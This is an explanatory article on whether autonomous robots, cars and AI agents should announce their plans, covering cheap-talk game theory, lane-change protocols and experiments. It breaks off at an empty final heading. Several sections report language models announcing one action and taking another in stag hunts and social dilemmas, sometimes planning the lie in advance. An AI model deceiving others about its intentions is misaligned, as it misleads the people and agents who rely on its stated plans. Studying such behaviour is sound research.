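# Should autonomous agents announce their planned actions to each other and to humans?

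## What it means for a machine to announce a plan

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or software that books a trip for its owner. Some of these agents can send a declared plan, which is a message in which the agent states what it is going to do. Other machines may use the message to adjust their movements, and people may use it to get out of the way, to object, or to check later whether the agent did what it announced.

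Suppose two delivery robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Either could go first, but if both drive on, they block each other, and if both stop, they may then set off again at the same moment. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots negotiate doorways and corridors, defines such encounters as ones in which every route one robot would prefer overlaps every route the other would prefer, in both place and time. The robots have the same incentives and information, and several solutions are equally good, so without a tie-breaker they can deadlock or oscillate. One robot can guess what the other will do, or the other can announce its plan.

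### Prediction, intention, declared plan and commitment

An observer makes a prediction without any message from the machine it observes. Robot B measures robot A's position, heading and speed, and computes where A will probably be in two seconds. In the simulations of *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model to prevent the sidewalk salsa?* (2025), virtual pedestrians used only a robot's lateral position and heading to form a belief about the side on which it would pass them. A robot trained against this pedestrian model learned to move in a way that made its side obvious, and the risk computed for the pedestrians fell. Prediction can therefore work well, but some uncertainty remains. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a report by the European telecommunications standards body, attributes this uncertainty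 to things that no sensor can observe, such as another road user's chosen route or preferred level of comfort. Road users compensate by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps, which delays everyone.

A robot's intention is the course of action that its planning software has selected and is following, which need not be anything mental. *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) represents a car's intention as a set of ranges. Over a period from t to t + T, the car's inputs (such as acceleration) and outputs (such as speed) will stay within stated bounds that are narrower than the car's physical limits. For example, a car might intend to keep to the leftmost lane for the next 8 seconds, at 29 to 32 metres per second, with an acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 metres per second squared. The ranges leave room for details that the planning software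 has not yet settled, and most intentions have such gaps. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* gives the example of George, who intends to make a Caprese salad before he has decided where to buy the tomatoes. Any person or machine with limited time to think will likewise have intentions with some details undecided.

A declared plan is a message that conveys some part of an agent's intention to others, and it may be incomplete, out of date or false. It can be very short, like a turn signal, or longer, like a list of positions and times for the next few seconds.

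A commitment is an obligation to another party, and outsiders can see whether the agent keeps it. Announcing a plan does not create a commitment. If A broadcasts that it will enter the doorway in three seconds, B learns of the plan, but A has no obligation to B to follow it. Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robot fleets sharing one building, is an example. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, a central schedule holds the intended trajectories of all the robots, checks them for conflicts and notifies the fleets, which then negotiate. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, a user, alex-roba, complained that when a negotiation fails the robots keep following the conflicting plans. A developer replied that this had been a deliberate choice early in the project. The schedule shared the robots' intended trajectories but did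 not oblige any robot to stop when a negotiation failed.

### The four classes of cooperation

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, sorts the messages that vehicles can exchange into four classes in its standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (current edition 2025). ETSI uses the same four. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* reprints SAE's one-line explanation of each class. SAE wrote the classes for roads, but they also fit the doorway.

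| Class | SAE's gloss | At the doorway | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | "Here I am and what I see" | A broadcasts its position and speed | Where A will go next |
| B: intent sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | A broadcasts that it will occupy the doorway from second 3 to second 6 | Whether B will make room |
| C: agreement seeking | "Let's do this together" | A proposes to go first while B waits; B accepts, refuses or proposes the reverse | Whether both will do as they agreed |
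| D: prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | The building's traffic controller orders B to wait | Whether the controller may give the order, and whether B can carry it out |

Status sharing helps most where sensors cannot reach. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), from a European project's glossary that reproduces the definitions in the 2021 edition of J3216, gives the example of a roadside device that alerts approaching cars to a pedestrian near a crosswalk. B could learn in the same way that A is coming round a blind corner, but it would still have to predict what A will do next.

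Intent sharing tells each robot the other's plan, so neither has to guess, but it does not decide which one goes first. If both announce at the same moment that they will go first, each learns of the conflict early, but neither has any reason to be the one that yields. Both may then revise their plans and announce that they will wait. A rule that both already follow, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first, would resolve the conflict. Otherwise they need to exchange proposals.

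FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes intent sharing from agreement seeking by the content of the message. A sender that shares its intent describes its own plan, whereas one that seeks agreement also proposes what another party should do. ETSI allows the recipient to reply with an explicit yes or no, or indirectly by changing the path it broadcasts. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) notes that the indirect reply comes close to intent sharing, since the sender has to infer consent from the new path. Explicit negotiation assures every party that the others have agreed to the same manoeuvre, but not that the manoeuvre will happen. The J3216 definition allows for agents that do not follow an agreed plan, and it requires every participant to operate competently whatever the others do.

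Prescriptive cooperation does not require B's consent at the time. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), it rests on an earlier understanding that the receiver will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, and the sender may be a transport authority or a fleet's operations centre. ETSI points out that a red traffic light already works this way. Real robots often mix the classes of cooperation. Open-RMF's *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation* distinguishes "read-only" robots, which report where they are going and accept no commands, from "traffic-light" robots, which report their path and will pause or resume on request but cannot take another route.

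### Messages for machines and messages for people

A machine can use a declared plan only if the message gives exact places and times in a format and frame of reference that sender and receiver share. Shared formats come from standards bodies. The German car industry association VDA, for example, added path sharing to version 3.0 of its interface between mobile robots and fleet-control software. Carmakers have their own message formats for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio. Speed matters as much. Häfner and colleagues put the limit for negotiating a manoeuvre between cars at about one second, because traffic may change too much if it takes longer.

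Plans also go stale, so receivers need a way to discount them. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan, 2026) describes exploration robots that mark each plan with the time they made it. A receiver discards any plan older than five seconds and multiplies the weight of the k-th future step by e^(−0.02k), so the tenth step counts for about 82% as much as an immediate one. Frequent repetition guards against lost messages. When Wang and colleagues simulated a car that sent its intent every tenth of a second, the benefit to the receiver barely changed even when only a fifth of the messages arrived.

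Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, asked ten people to work out a warehouse robot's goal from written statements of its planned actions, shown one at a time. The plans averaged about nine actions, and participants chose among three possible goals or answered that they did not know. When the statements followed the order of the plan ("I will navigate to the central corridor"), participants needed almost the whole plan before they could name the goal reliably. Another method picked the actions that best distinguished the true plan from the alternatives, such as which object the robot would grab and which door it would leave by. After seeing about two of these actions, participants answered correctly 85% of the time.

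Ten people reading text on a screen is weak evidence, and naming a robot's goal is easier than deciding in time whether to step back. The result still suggests that a good message gives a person only the parts of the plan that bear on their question. But a supervisor who has read only two of nine steps can't check whether the robot carries out the other seven as planned. An agent may therefore need to send both a short version and a full version of its plan, and somebody then has to make sure that they match.

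### Why behaviour departs from a declared plan

Robot A announces that it will clear the doorway by second 6 but clears it at second 9. This can happen in three different ways.

A may have made an honest error. Its planner predicted that it would arrive on time, and the message reported this accurately, but the wheels slipped or A misjudged its own position. ETSI notes that a car's declared path can lie in the wrong lane if the car's estimate of its own position is slightly off. A person who forgets to signal before turning has also made an honest error.

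Or A may have changed its plan for a good reason, such as stopping because a child stepped into the corridor. The message was accurate when A sent it, and A was right to stop. Agents act on incomplete plans while conditions change, so some revision is normal, and a system that punished every revision would also punish careful agents.

Or A may have lied. Its planner expected second 9 from the start, and A announced second 6 so that B would hold back and leave it the doorway. What makes this a lie is a mismatch between message and intention at the moment of sending. (There is an awkward neighbour. Suppose A meant to wait and said so, then saw an advantage in going first. The message was sincere, so A did not lie, but if the two had agreed on the order A has broken a commitment.)

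B sees the same thing in all three cases, a robot that is three seconds late. The cause lies in what A's planner contained when A sent the message and what A's sensors registered afterwards. A single late arrival proves little. If, hypothetically, one robot in a hundred lies about its timing and is late 90% of the time, while honest robots are late 10% of the time, then one late arrival raises the probability that A is a liar from 1% to about 8%. After three in a row, it is about 88%. This calculation assumes that honest delays are independent, and they may not be. A robot with a worn wheel sensor is late every time without intending to deceive anyone.

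Better evidence would be the planner's own log, a record of the obstacle A met, or a prompt correction from A once it knew it would be late. A bias that always favours the sender is also suspicious. B usually has none of this evidence at the doorway. It also cannot test the message in advance because, as Häfner and colleagues observe, sensors can check a statement about the future only as far as one can project from present measurements.

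### The case for announcing and the case against

The main claim in favour of announcing plans is that receivers have to guess less. Wang and colleagues tested this on a track at the University of Michigan, where a stationary car waited to merge while another approached from 150 metres away at about 48 km/h. Software in the waiting car warned its driver once a merge ahead of the other car was no longer certain to be safe. When the approaching car held its speed, the warning came after 3.4 seconds with intent messages and 2.7 seconds with status messages alone. When the approaching car slowed down, it came after 5.0 and 2.8 seconds respectively. A later warning gave the driver more time to take a gap that was still safe. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of intent sharing, because the researchers derived the ranges declared in the messages from repeated runs of the same manoeuvre, and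 few cars on a public road could describe their next few seconds so accurately.

Machines that compare declared plans can find a conflict before any of them moves into it, which is the purpose of the Open-RMF schedule. A declared plan also leaves a record, so an inspector who finds robot A standing in the doorway can look up whether A had announced that it would stand there.

But a message can also create false confidence. If B drives faster towards the door because A has announced that it will wait, an error by A does more harm than if B had relied on its own sensors. SAE says that nothing in its document implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

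Announced plans can also make a group rigid, because agents avoid space that another agent has said it plans to use. Jamwal and colleagues had five simulated robots map a tunnel. Robots that ignored each other's plans took an average of 107.5 seconds to cover 95% of it, and robots that swapped plans with their neighbours took 100.4. When the researchers also relayed plans from more distant robots and added a penalty for driving near another robot's announced path, the time rose to 117.4 seconds, longer than with no coordination. The same changes cut the time from 117.0 to 95.1 seconds in a simulated forest, but in a tunnel all the robots have to use the same passages. The extra information alone did not cause the slowdown, since robots that received everyone's plans without the penalty took 79.6 seconds in the tunnel.

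The remaining objections are that others can exploit announced plans and that attackers can send false ones. A delivery robot that publishes its route reveals something about its customers, and a competitor that knows when the robot will reach a doorway can arrive a second earlier. Open-RMF lets a robot on an emergency task post a conflict on purpose to force a negotiation, and a hostile robot could try the same to delay the others. On the road, digital certificates let a car verify that a message comes from a legitimate sender, but not that the sender will do what the message describes. As of 2023, Häfner and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed study of security for cooperative manoeuvres.

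## The stag hunt: when a stated plan can be believed

A receiver that knows who sent a declared plan still has to decide whether to believe it. Most declared plans are what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the common view that nobody has a reason to tell the truth in such messages and the common view that people who can talk will always reach the best outcome open to them. The listener's response to a message does change payoffs, so if speaker and listener want much the same thing, misleading the listener hurts the speaker as well.

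How much a receiver can trust a declared plan therefore depends on what the sender would gain if the plan were false. Game theorists study this with small games. Each player chooses one action without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination of actions.

### Aumann's objection

In "Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing" (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a listener should sometimes ignore a message even though both players would gain if it were true and she believed it. His example is a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. A rabbit hunter always catches something, and catches a little more if the other hunts stag. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

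| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations where neither player can do better by changing only her own choice. Either both hunt stag or both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is risky. Let p be the probability Artemis assigns to Calliope hunting stag. Hunting stag then gives Artemis 9p on average, and hunting rabbits gives her 8p + 7(1 − p), which is 7 + p. Stag is better only if 9p > 7 + p, which means p > 7/8. If Artemis is 80% sure that Calliope will hunt stag, stag is worth 7.2 and rabbits 7.8, so she hunts rabbits even though she thinks Calliope will probably cooperate.

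Suppose Artemis can first tell Calliope, "I will hunt stag." Farrell and Rabin judge such a message by two tests. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the sender has an incentive to do what she said. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Artemis's message is self-committing. If Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag, because stag will give her 9 and hare only 8. Artemis expects this and faces the same comparison, so she hunts stag too.

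However, the message is not self-signalling. Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, but only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits, so she would send the message anyway. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it about what Artemis will do. Calliope learns only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which she could already see from the payoffs.

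Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking will still "do a good deal" to get both hunters to hunt stag. According to *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), Farrell had argued in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if a player chooses her action before her message, but much less clear if she speaks before she decides. If Artemis is still undecided when she speaks and expects Calliope to believe her, she has a good reason to hunt stag.

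Aumann's objection also depends on the 8 in the table. If it were a 7, a rabbit hunter would get 7 whatever the other hunter did. A hunter who planned to catch rabbits would then gain nothing by sending the other after a stag, so he would have no reason to lie. Hunting stag would still be risky, since it is the better choice only if p is above 7/9, or about 78%.

### Easier and harder games

In a pure coordination game, the players' interests coincide completely. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't mind which of three equally good restaurants they choose. If Susan says she is going to Eatery 2 and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want him to believe her. Her message therefore passes both tests and lets them coordinate. In theory, Roberto could ignore everything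 Susan says, and she would then have no reason to choose her words with care. But Farrell and Rabin think this absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

In a prisoner's dilemma the same sort of message fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint project. Each gets 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Low effort is worth one point more to Susan whatever Roberto does, so a promise of high effort gives her no incentive to keep it, even if he believes her. She also wants him to work hard whatever she plans herself. (Farrell and Rabin add that real people, playing for moderate stakes, often behave as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, and this turns the dilemma back into a coordination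 game.)

Both robots at the doorway would rather go in either order than block each other, so "I will go first" is credible when only one robot sends it, but not when both do. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment by Cooper and co-authors (1989) on a similar game, in which players coordinated much less well when both sent messages than when only one did. At a doorway, it may be better for only one robot to announce its plan.

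### Experiments with people

Players in a stag hunt seem to need messages from both sides to reach the better outcome reliably. Cooper and co-authors (1992), as summarised by Clark and colleagues, had people play the game with and without messages. Without messages, most players took the safe option. When both players announced their intentions at the same time, almost all pairs reached the better outcome, but announcements from only one player helped much less. One likely reason is that a lone sender hears nothing back and still has to guess whether the listener will take the risk. The experiment did not test Aumann's objection, because the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so nobody who chose it had a motive to lie.

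Clark and colleagues tested it by comparing a game of that kind with Aumann's. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester and assigned 40 to each game with messages and 40 to each game without. Everyone played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before making their choice, and the instructions stated that they did not have to keep to it.

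| | Safe option pays a fixed amount | Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who announced cooperation and then cooperated | 87% | 45% |
| Players who cooperated after both had announced it | over 96% | under 50% |

Players announced cooperation about equally often in the two games, in 88% of cases from the fourth round on, but they kept their word less often in Aumann's game. After both players had promised to cooperate in that game, each could expect the other to do so less than half the time, far below the 7/8 that makes the risk worthwhile. At 50%, cooperating yields 4.5 on average and the safe option 7.5. Messages also raised the share of rounds in Aumann's game in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. The change in payoffs itself makes cooperation slightly riskier, but this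 probably explains little of the gap, since behaviour in the two games did not differ significantly when players could not send messages.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Farrell's idea about order in a version of Aumann's game where only one player sent a message. Messages worked well when the sender wrote them before choosing an action, but they were much less credible when the receiver knew the sender had already chosen. This supports Farrell, but order can't be the whole explanation, because the players in Manchester also announced before they chose and still broke most of their agreements. The two experiments differed in who could send messages, among other things, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

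### Experiments with language models

Language models can play the same games, with the rules and payoffs written into their prompts. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Anyone who hunted hare got 3, and a stag hunter got nothing if any player chose hare. Without messages, the models cooperated 0% of the time. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, they cooperated 96.7% of the time, and the word was usually "stag".

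The paper does not state how many stag hunts were run. This game also gives hare hunters a fixed 3 points, so they have nothing to gain from deceiving the others, and Aumann's objection does not apply. The risk is moderate too, since hunting stag is the better choice once a player sees more than a 30% chance that all three others will do the same. The models did well, as people also do in this kind of game.

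In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) also tested how easily one false announcer could break this cooperation. Over 20 five-round games with the same four models and no liar, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one player announce "stag" but hunt hare every time. The other players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Choosing stag again could earn nothing, because the liar never changed. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good and earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and earned 0.45. The liar took 3 points when it would probably have earned 10 by hunting stag, so it resembles a saboteur or a faulty machine more than a selfish player.

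What the models knew about the channel mattered as well. When El Mir and colleagues told each player that it could see messages only from its two neighbours, all four hunted stag in just 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the players, the figure was 100%. (They also removed the number of players from the prompt in that version, which may account for some of the difference.)

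Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, measured how often models announce one thing and do another. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with 144 trials per model in each condition. The model chose an action, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who moved last. Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling for this order of play. In a two-player stag hunt, the message contradicted the action in 310 of about 2,590 trials, or 12%. In 244 of these, the model claimed the cooperative option but had taken the safe one, so most of the contradictions were not random slips.

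Taylor and Bergen also used matching pennies, a game in which one player can win only if the other loses. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often when the other player had yet to move than when the message came too late to affect that player's move. The sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. With it, GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting entirely, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often.

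For newer models, the most quoted figure comes from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that nine models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers, rather than the models, chose these announcements. They worked through the possible combinations in six one-shot games, told each model what it had supposedly announced, and asked what it would do. Many of the assigned announcements were poor plans that a sensible player would abandon, so 56.6% is not a rate of lying. The breakdown by motive is more useful, and it shows that models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those where their gain came at the group's expense. Most models seldom acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking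 their word.

In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five copies of one model played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Each figure below is the share of announcements that the player did not follow, based on 1,000 decisions across 20 repetitions.

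| Game | The conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward, and effort is costly | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Public goods | Contributions help the group but cost the giver | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | One player must give up a small gain or all lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
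| Tragedy of the commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Diner's dilemma | The group splits the bill, so expensive orders cost others | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |

The weakest-link game is the closest to a stag hunt. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. If the others choose 5, the best reply is 5. A player who secretly plans an effort of 2 gains nothing by persuading the others to choose 5, because the lowest effort sets the reward. Players therefore have little reason to lie. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement and earned the maximum. GPT-5.2 and Llama broke 57% and 72% of their announcements in the first round, but only about 10% in the last.

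The diner's dilemma is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. An expensive dish gives the diner 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but the bill is split five ways, so the diner pays only 1.2 of that and gains 3.8 whatever the others order. Theory therefore predicts that promises to order the cheap dish will be worthless, and GPT-5.2 behaved as predicted. But the rates of broken announcements in the table don't show how selfishly a model played. Claude broke every announcement in the first round, then kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly said so in advance. Llama usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all five of its copies better off than the five copies of GPT-5.2.

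The private plans help to distinguish lies from changes of mind. Where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly all their announcements, their private plans already included over 90% of the breaches, so those messages were false when the models sent them. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plans included only 4.5% of its breaches, and the rest look like reactions to what the others had announced. But the plans are also text that the models wrote, and may not reflect what produced their choices.

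Shi and colleagues also mixed models from different companies. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama player among four Claude players earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude players earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The prompts told all players to maximise their own payoff, and the researchers warn against using these rates as estimates for systems in real use.

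Sender and receiver may also disagree about what a word means. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another game, Claude used "cooperation" to mean the outcome in which both players defect. An opponent who understood the word in its usual sense would be misled even if Claude did exactly what it intended.

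### When a penalty makes honesty pay

A penalty can supply the incentive that the game lacks. Suppose a false message brings its sender a gain g, others detect it with probability d, and a sender who is caught pays a penalty P. On average the lie is worth g − dP more than honesty. Honesty therefore pays when

g < d × P.

In Aumann's game, a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gains 1 (8 − 7) by persuading the other to hunt stag. If half of all lies are detected, any penalty above 2 removes the motive to lie, and "I will hunt stag" becomes self-signalling. In the diner's dilemma the gain is 3.8, so if others notice only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 38, more than five times the most a diner can earn in a round.

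Penalties other than fines can also make a promise believable. Farrell and Rabin note that when two firms promise each other to restrict output, the promise may become self-signalling if cheating leaves the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated. In a long game with many players, such as Diplomacy, the others can punish a known liar by refusing to deal with them.

Punishment can also leave everybody worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a public goods game in which players could spend one token to take three from someone else. Allowing messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, as players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Players in that game could punish anyone for any reason. Shi and colleagues left penalties specifically for broken announcements to future work.

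Such penalties would have to spare players who change their plans for good reason. In the Manchester game with a fixed safe payoff, three quarters of the players who announced cooperation and then played safe were responding to an opponent who had announced the safe option. A rule for the stag hunt could spare them by applying the penalty only when both players had announced cooperation.

Even then, the checks will penalise some honest players by mistake. If this happens with probability f, an honest sender loses fP on average, and the condition becomes g < (d − f) × P. With the earlier hypothetical robots, where liars are late 90% of the time and honest robots 10%, the penalty for each late arrival must exceed 1.25 times the gain from lying. If honest robots were late as often as liars, no penalty for lateness, however large, would deter lying.

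## Cars that broadcast their trajectories and negotiate lane changes

A driver changing lanes on a busy motorway has much the same problem as the robots at the doorway, but at 120 km/h. The driver needs a gap, and whether one appears depends on what several other drivers do in the next few seconds. People manage with turn signals, light braking and guesswork. Automated cars could instead broadcast their planned trajectories and send each other requests for room.

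A car has little reason to misreport its path, because a collision would hurt its own passengers. Their interests conflict more when one car asks another to make room for a lane change, because the first gains a place in the faster lane and the second has to slow down.

### From awareness messages to planned trajectories

Cars with V2V radio already send short awareness messages. ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026) specifies them for Europe. Each message contains the car's time-stamped position, speed and heading, and about every half second the car adds details that change more slowly, such as which exterior lights are on. A receiving car compares this with its own position and speed, estimates the risk of a collision and can warn its driver. American cars use a similar message, the basic safety message. The standard contents describe only the car's present state, apart from a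 flashing indicator, which shows that the driver intends to turn or change lanes.

Manoeuvre coordination messages describe a car's possible movements over the next few seconds. They contain trajectories, which ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) defines as planned paths with details such as times, speeds and headings. The car sends the planned trajectory it will follow if no other car makes room, and the desired trajectory it would follow if one did. For example, the planned trajectory of a car stuck behind a lorry might keep it there at 80 km/h, while its desired trajectory has it moving left in three seconds and speeding up to 120 km/h. Nearby cars can work out what help it needs by comparing the two.

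According to Häfner and colleagues, cars in the European design share their trajectories and reply to each other indirectly, while cars in the American design negotiate explicitly over who will occupy a piece of road. The American rules are in SAE International's J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023).

ETSI also provides for cars that offer to make room before another car asks, and for roadside stations that suggest manoeuvres. A station at a toll plaza, for instance, could direct each car to the best gate for its type, given the current queues.

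### One lane change, step by step

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated lane changes with a protocol that follows J3186. Suppose car A is behind a lorry and is trying to move into the next lane, but car B is in the way.

1. A decides whether to ask. It sends a request only if two conditions hold. A lane change within the next 5 seconds would benefit A, but B's planned trajectory blocks it. And the change would become safe and efficient if B braked at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then held its new speed.
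2. A broadcasts a request every 100 milliseconds. If B has not responded after 1 second, A drops the request.
3. If B agrees, it sends a response.
4. A sends confirmations every 100 milliseconds while B brakes and A changes lanes.
5. A either completes the lane change or aborts it. It aborts if traffic develops in an unexpected way, or if the manoeuvre takes more than 3 seconds longer than A first estimated.

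*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. Every coordination message contains the identifiers of both cars, a number for the manoeuvre, and the times it started and should finish. B can refuse by promptly broadcasting an unchanged plan, without sending a special message. If B accepts, it sends a status message every 100 milliseconds during the manoeuvre. This version halves the time for negotiation to 500 milliseconds.

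B gives up very little by braking for one second. Its speed falls by 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h, and five seconds after it starts to brake, it is 9 metres, or roughly two car lengths, behind where it would otherwise have been. So A has to forecast the traffic quite accurately, because an error of a few metres can use up much of the extra space.

A can check whether B does what it agreed to do. In the 2026 version, A changes lanes only once the gap is large enough, which its own sensors can measure. ETSI adds that B's ordinary awareness messages will show it slowing down, so they serve as an implicit acknowledgement of the agreement. If B agrees to brake and then doesn't, no gap opens, and A loses a few seconds. The greater danger comes after A has started to cross the line, when B could still speed up and close the gap.

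### How often the cars transmit

All the cars in an area share the same radio channel, so they cannot all transmit constantly. Under ETSI's rules, a car sends an awareness message at least once and at most ten times a second. Within those limits, it sends a new one when it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last. A car at 120 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.12 seconds, so it transmits up to about eight times a second, while a car stopped in traffic transmits once a second. If the channel is crowded, a car may have to wait up to a second between messages. Receivers never forward awareness messages to other cars.

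Planned trajectories need fewer updates because, as long as a car keeps to its plan, the others can find its expected position in its last message. In the simulations, a car broadcast a new plan only if the plan had changed significantly or a second had passed since the last broadcast. A motorway with six lanes and 25 vehicles per kilometre in each lane holds 150 vehicles per kilometre. If they all drive steadily, those 150 vehicles send 150 plans a second, compared with 1,500 if each repeated its plan every 100 milliseconds. Only the two cars involved in a negotiation send requests and confirmations at the faster rate, for a few seconds at most.

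### What shared trajectories added in simulation

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated 5 kilometres of motorway with three lanes in each direction. Four fifths of the vehicles were cars, with desired speeds around 120 km/h, and the rest were lorries, with desired speeds around 80 km/h. The road was clear in one scenario, and in the other a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane halfway along.

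The researchers compared two ways for car A to forecast the traffic before requesting help. In the baseline, A predicted that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speed. With intent sharing, A had the planned trajectories of the vehicles immediately behind it and of all vehicles up to 500 metres ahead. The table gives the number of coordinated lane changes per vehicle per hour. Density is in vehicles per kilometre per lane.

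| Road | Density | Forecast | Successful | Unsuccessful | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57.3% |
| Clear | 15 | Intent sharing | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85.2% |
| Clear | 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41.0% |
| Clear | 25 | Intent sharing | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79.1% |
| Obstacle | 15 | Constant speed | 4.4 | 3.6 | 55.3% |
| Obstacle | 15 | Intent sharing | 5.3 | 1.0 | 84.6% |
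| Obstacle | 25 | Constant speed | 4.5 | 5.0 | 47.3% |
| Obstacle | 25 | Intent sharing | 6.0 | 1.6 | 78.9% |

The 41.0% baseline success rate for the clear road at the higher density does not match the counts, since 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures give 49.5%. If the counts are right, intent sharing raised the rate by about 30 percentage points instead of 38. The other rows match their counts to within rounding.

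Much of the improvement came from cars making fewer unsuccessful requests. On the clear road at the lower density, intent sharing added only 0.3 successful lane changes per vehicle per hour but removed 2.4 unsuccessful attempts. Avoiding these is useful because B has usually slowed down for nothing in a failed attempt, and the cars behind B may have had to slow down too. In denser traffic, intent sharing also produced more successful lane changes. With the obstacle in place, their number rose by a third, from 4.5 to 6.0.

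At 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, the obstacle led cars to attempt more coordinated lane changes because they had to get out of the blocked lane. At 25, they attempted fewer because the obstacle caused congestion, and car A more often found in advance that car B would have to brake too hard, so it didn't send a request.

Intent sharing also improved the timing. In most successful manoeuvres with intent sharing, A changed lanes at almost exactly the planned time, whereas with the constant-speed forecast it was often noticeably early or late.

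### Why the gain on real roads would be smaller

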